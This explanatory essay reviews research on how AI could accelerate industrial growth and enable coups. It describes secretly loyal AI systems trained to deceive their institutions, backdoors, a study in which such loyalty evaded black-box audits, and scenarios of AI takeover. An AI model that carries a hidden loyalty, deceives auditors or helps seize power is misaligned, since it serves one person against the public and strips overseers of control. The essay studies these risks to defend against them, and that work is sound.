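In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder shows that each essential industry limits how fast the whole economy can grow. The limit depends on how long the industry's equipment takes to pay for itself, so one slow industry could cancel out much of the progress made elsewhere.

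Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would be the obstacle, because producers have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. But producers often had decades to switch to substitutes in the past, and they would have much less time in an economy that doubled every year.

Binder's figures for individual minerals are more persuasive. Average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times larger, copper mines would need roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne, and ores would be near the point where extraction takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, mining is only about 1% of total output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

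Energy is a more serious constraint. Building the equipment for an economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one.

Chip factories are harder to assess. Commenters on Binder's first instalment argued that the chip industry is so complex, and its lead times so long, that it might not be able to expand quickly at any price. Binder replied that chips would be a fairly small part of the total capital and that producers could start more factories to make up for the delays. He also said he had not studied the problem in detail, and that it might not show up in his tables because chipmaking might be counted within a larger industry.

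Shortages of power and components are already delaying data centres. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that bottlenecks tightened even as consumption rose. Developers have to wait for grid connections, and power equipment and memory chips are in short supply. These delays occur in an economy that relies on human builders, so they don't show how fast robots could expand the grid, but they do show that very large investment doesn't quickly remove every shortage. Robots could make more transformers, but governments would still decide where to allow new power lines.

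Demand might also run out. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only a little over three doublings. People might want much more, but growth far beyond that would probably need another motive, such as military competition.

### Robot production in 2026

Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output has been doubling every six months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI. That pace is a poor guide to future growth because output started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, an established product, is 570,000 units a year and would take about eight years to double at its recent growth rate.

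Price is becoming less of an obstacle, although most current humanoid robots can do little useful work. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

If humanoid robots suddenly became capable, parts would soon run short. Humanoids need precision gearboxes, called reducers, that convert a motor's fast spin into slow, powerful movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer went to humanoids. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

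Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If each robot did the work of four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, ten million would add the equivalent of 40 million workers a year, compared with the billions of people who do physical work today. The forecast assumes human managers and leaves out robots building robots, so it estimates how quickly an industrial explosion could start.

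Faster growth has a precedent in the Second World War, when American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. But the country managed this partly by converting car factories, and it could convert each factory only once.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a small lead can become overwhelming. Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), using a simple equation for an economy whose growth rate is proportional to its size:

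Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc produces 60% of world output, another produces the other 40%, and they neither trade nor share technology. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc's share has risen to 86%. Once the larger bloc has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

A country would need more than half of world output to do this, because otherwise the rest of the world could trade together and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

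The harder condition is stopping other countries from copying the leader's technology. Foreign companies could take apart any robot they bought, and an American AI company would earn more by directing existing German factories than by leaving them idle. Davidson therefore thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spying and copying happen at human speed and would not accelerate with the leader's economy. But other countries would have AI too, and could use it to copy faster.

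But copying AI models might not be enough to catch up. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower competing in AI capability, economic use and computing infrastructure. In an essay on the report, Sytsma argues that cheaper models can close the capability gap without closing the one in infrastructure.

American policy currently spreads technology through exports but also restricts it through controls on AI chip sales. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left non-industrial countries far behind, and calls for American dominance, partly through technology exports.

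Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it could get there in nine months if its capital doubled every month. If its capital doubled every year, it would have only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. Outgrowing its own country would be easier. By Binder's measure, American productive capital, including the public infrastructure that industry uses, is worth about $34 trillion. The company would need just over five doublings to match that, which would still take just over five years at one doubling a year, and the government would have strong reasons to intervene. Davidson thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a company will outgrow the world. He raised his estimate of the probability after deciding that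 rapid software progress might come first and make physical capital multiply faster.

### Whether authoritarian states would grow faster

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 Forethought conversation, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage, and whether they could win the industrial race after losing the race to advanced AI. One possible advantage is that authoritarian governments may find it easier to hold down consumption, which leaves more to reinvest. Binder compares two equally large economies that could each grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first is about twice as large as the second after two years. Authoritarian governments may also find it easier to override objections to new mines, factories and power lines.

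The advantage isn't certain, because democracies could also save more if they feared falling behind. Binder expects competition to push most countries and companies to do so. Delay could be more damaging, because when production doubles every year, a country that starts two years late faces a rival with four times its output.

Davidson and MacAskill also discussed why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long countries have recently taken to double their output. But the comparison works only if technology advances along with production, because an economy that doubles by building more of the same robots would have more weapons without having more advanced ones.

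Automation would also make governments less dependent on their citizens. Binder argues that rulers have had to answer to the public partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that governments funded by oil can often ignore their people. He warns that every state could come to resemble a petrostate if machines generated the tax revenue and did the fighting.

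## AI-enabled coups: how a few people could seize power without human support

Even a government funded by oil needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse, and sometimes do. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did fire him, but their departures caused an uproar that badly weakened Nixon.

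Forethought's coups report starts from the premise that if AI could do the jobs of the people a coup normally depends on, a leader would no longer need their support. Strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective, because AI systems and robots could do the strikers' work. After taking power, the leader could also replace the allies who had helped, whereas dictators today have to keep their supporters content.

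Coups usually take one of two forms. In a military coup, officers suddenly seize power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power one at a time. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Davidson thinks AI could weaken that protection, make executive coups easier, and even allow the head of an AI company to stage a coup.

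### How large an AI workforce could be

*AI-Enabled Coups* estimates how many copies of a human-level AI system one company could run in 2030. Epoch AI had projected that the largest AI company would own the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, that year. Each H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation the chips would perform roughly 10^23. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies.

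Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour the upper end of this range or higher. They think recent AI progress makes the lower estimates of the brain's computation more plausible, and they expect AI researchers to find ways of doing the same work with less computation than a brain uses.

Because AI copies can work around the clock, 10 billion of them would equal about 50 billion human workers, but a million would equal only 5 million, compared with about 20 million people working in research and development worldwide. Five million AI workers might still outnumber the human specialists in weapons design or hacking, but probably not by the "orders of magnitude" claimed in the coups report.

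### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if its developers openly build it to obey one person or a small group. Suppose a military replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. In some situations, the robots would carry out an illegal order. Davidson points out that military drones have never checked whether their orders were legal. He thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

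A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution while covertly serving someone else. The person most likely to arrange this is the chief executive of an AI company who has replaced most of its researchers with AI. He could order the AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model would help make its successors loyal too. Eventually the military might buy equipment designed by secretly loyal systems.

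A secretly loyal system would pursue one person's interests even in situations nobody had foreseen, whereas a simple backdoor makes a model misbehave only on a few inputs that somebody chose in advance, such as a code word. Secret loyalty also differs from misalignment because someone trains the system to deceive people. A misaligned system might deceive people too, but in pursuit of goals that its developers never meant to give it.

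Exclusive access to powerful AI could enable a coup even if the AI had no unusual loyalty. Suppose a government merges the country's AI companies into one project for security reasons and lets only the president and a few officials use the strongest models. Those models might be ordinary, obedient assistants, but nobody else would have anything as good for strategy, hacking or weapons design. A short lead could be enough if the software feedback loop made progress very fast. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress in the first four months after AI took over AI research.

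These advantages reinforce one another. A company head whose AI researchers openly obey him can use them to plant secret loyalties in models, and exclusive access to the best models makes it harder for auditors to find those loyalties. A head of state with exclusive access could get expert advice on how to push loyal systems into the army. Secretly loyal models could also do poor work for everyone except the person they serve, who would then have exclusive access to their full abilities.

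A company chief would still face more obstacles than a head of state, who could act openly and claim the authority to do so. Davidson notes that someone might invent a better test years later and discover the secret loyalty in an old model. Armed forces would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and it might be impossible to control them all through one company's models.

### How control could become a coup

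Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four ways someone could use military AI in a coup. The command structure might give one person too much authority, the systems might be secretly loyal to the coup's leader, or an attacker might hack them. Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI could also build a separate force in secret. This doesn't require the army to have automated anything, but it does require AI that can design and manufacture weapons with almost no human help.

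Only part of an army would need to be automated. Small forces can carry out a coup, but only if larger ones don't intervene. The coups report mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon. It dates the Gabon coup to 1963 and counts it as a success, but the coup took place in February 1964 and French troops restored the president within days.

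Soldiers often stay out of the way of a coup because they want to be on the winning side and avoid killing one another. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers believe that everyone else has accepted it. If a tenth of a country's military AI systems backed a coup and the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, that tenth might be enough.

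AI could also help a leader without robots. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let them watch far more people and prosecute opponents selectively. This would require much less advanced AI than a robot army would. Davidson thinks the systems of 2025 could already do a good deal of surveillance and online censorship.

### Davidson's estimate of the risk

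In a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, rebroadcast by The Cognitive Revolution as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guesses that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. He would put the risk of a coup at around 2% based on existing political trends alone, without AI. His reasons are that AI is improving quickly, almost nothing constrains AI companies, and American institutions are doing a poor job of constraining the president.

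Davidson also gave a figure of 10% on AXRP, but called it "very made up". He said that someone would have to be willing to do something egregious and that the plan would then have to work, and suggested about 40% for each, which multiplies to 16%. He then realised that the total should perhaps be higher, because companies and governments offer separate routes. Two independent routes at 16% each would give 29%, so his reasoning doesn't support 10% in particular. The number mainly shows that he takes the risk about as seriously as AI takeover, to which he also gives roughly 10%.

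### Rules and security

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around security. Companies have already adopted some rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is less direct, ruling out the use of the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

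Such rules constrain only models that have learned to follow them. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. OpenAI has described research models that it trains to comply even with unsafe requests. Someone planning a coup would look for a model like that, and senior executives are best placed to demand one.

Security measures therefore have to apply to executives too. The coups report recommends that companies log all use of unrestricted models, require several people to approve access, or avoid making such models. Separate teams should control different stages of training so that nobody can alter a model alone. Because these measures slow researchers down, the report recommends developing less disruptive versions before someone can use a crisis as an excuse to drop the safeguards.

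### Whether audits can find a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect a simple version of secret loyalty. They trained three small language models to encourage users to take extreme, harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held suitable extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations with such users, but almost never when the user lacked those views or the conversation concerned a different politician.

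The auditors could question the models and read their answers but could not look inside them. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew what kind of user would set it off. When the auditors knew which politician the models favoured, the best technique worked in at most 17% of attempts. An automated auditing system couldn't reliably tell the trained models from untouched ones unless it knew both the politician and the kind of user. Even then, the smallest untouched model often gave answers that looked loyal, so a real audit could have produced false alarms.

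Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out suspicious examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it made more mistakes as the examples became rarer. This supports the coups report's recommendation that auditors see training data and code as well as the finished model. In an earlier experiment that the report cites, every team with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team without access failed.

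These models were tiny by 2026 standards, and their loyalty was closer to a backdoor than to the flexible kind that could support a coup. A more general loyalty might be easier to find because it would show more often, but a more capable model might hide it better. Inspecting the data also works only if the company hands over the real set, and a chief executive who had planted a loyalty would have a strong motive to withhold it.

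### Several suppliers and shared access

If one company supplied all of an army's AI, a single secret loyalty or security flaw could compromise all of it. The coups report therefore recommends buying from several companies. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. Orders should also pass through several officials, so that no one person commands enough machines to stage a coup.

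The Pentagon is bringing its drone programmes together. It aims to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, according to a memo reported by DefenseScoop in December 2026. A single command doesn't make the machines loyal to one person, since human armies also have unified commands. The important questions are whose orders the machines will follow and whether anyone can veto them.

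International rules may not settle those questions. The Science Diplomat reported that governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding. A treaty could also restrict how countries use such weapons against one another without regulating who controls them at home.

Sharing access to powerful AI prevents one group from monopolising it, but could also help terrorists and hostile states. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would therefore share some capabilities more widely than others. They would make strategic advice widely available, give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems, and keep weapons design secret, with several government bodies overseeing it.

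Anthropic followed roughly this order with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This gave defenders a head start, but it also meant that a private company decided who could use a powerful capability first.

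### Why the authors want to act early

The case for acting now depends on nobody yet knowing who will come out ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China, which could agree in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will share power. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Within the United States, almost everyone would currently agree that no tiny group should control the government, but people who saw a chance of joining that group might change their minds.

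MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can't leave this problem to a later, aligned superintelligence, because someone could seize power with less advanced AI and would then control the superintelligence when it arrived. They expect this danger to come before that of AI taking over by itself, because it would be easier for an AI system to take over with the help of people who already had power.

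Elections might also come too late to help. In an interview with Gus Docker, rebroadcast by The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson said the whole period of danger could begin and end within one four-year term. Politicians would still worry about the next election, but voters couldn't remove them before then.

### Objections

A powerful leader could remove the safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that governments can't change a supplier's terms of service on their own, and that others who would lose influence could resist. They also expect that many leaders would take power if it were easy but wouldn't dismantle a series of protections to get it. This last reply is the most convincing. The reply about terms of service is weaker, because Davidson concedes on the AXRP podcast that companies could have little bargaining power against a president who demanded unrestricted models.

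Warnings about coups could also encourage them. A president might take over an AI company out of fear of its chief, and the chief might build a secret loyalty into the company's AI systems as protection against the president. Since only one group can win, most people would do better to work together to prevent any coup. But that argument is least persuasive to whoever is closest to winning, which is another reason to make agreements early.

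Another objection is that preventing coups might be a mistake if AI takeover would be much worse. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A human takeover that prevented an AI takeover would then reduce the expected loss whenever the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

This calculation treats the two risks as unrelated. But a coup leader would have to give AI systems control of armed force, with few humans to supervise them because most people would oppose the coup. Misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to take over. If the AI systems handed power to the leader, they would probably be well aligned, so an AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. Successful coups would therefore mostly happen where nobody would otherwise have taken over.

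Many safeguards, such as audits and monitoring, help against both dangers. The main conflict is over whether to have one AI project or several. A single project could reduce competitive pressure to neglect safety but would make exclusive access more likely. Davidson thinks a carefully designed single project could be safer than the present situation, but would prefer several well-regulated ones.

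AI that always obeyed the law could also cause problems. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. If AI ran the army and the civil service, its training would determine which side it took in a similar dispute. Davidson agreed that strict obedience to current law might lock in too much, and suggested training AI to consider how reasonable judges would rule.

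### Power without a coup

Hadshar has since argued that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she said that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed and might not work on vast, fast AI workforces. Elections could continue but stop mattering. In one scenario that 80,000 Hours discussed with her, the executives of a single AI company gradually come to dominate the United States and then the world. She also discussed power concentration with Nora Ammann of ARIA, a British government research agency, on Forethought's podcast.

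The coups report deliberately leaves out the case in which a company outgrows its state by legal means. Rules that stop AI from breaking the law would do little to prevent it. Requiring companies to disclose their capabilities and share access to them would help more, because rivals, legislators and voters could see what was happening and would have AI of their own. But people would still have to decide when to object, and a company that grows richer and more influential every month may never do anything as obviously wrong as ordering soldiers to dissolve parliament, which they could refuse to do.
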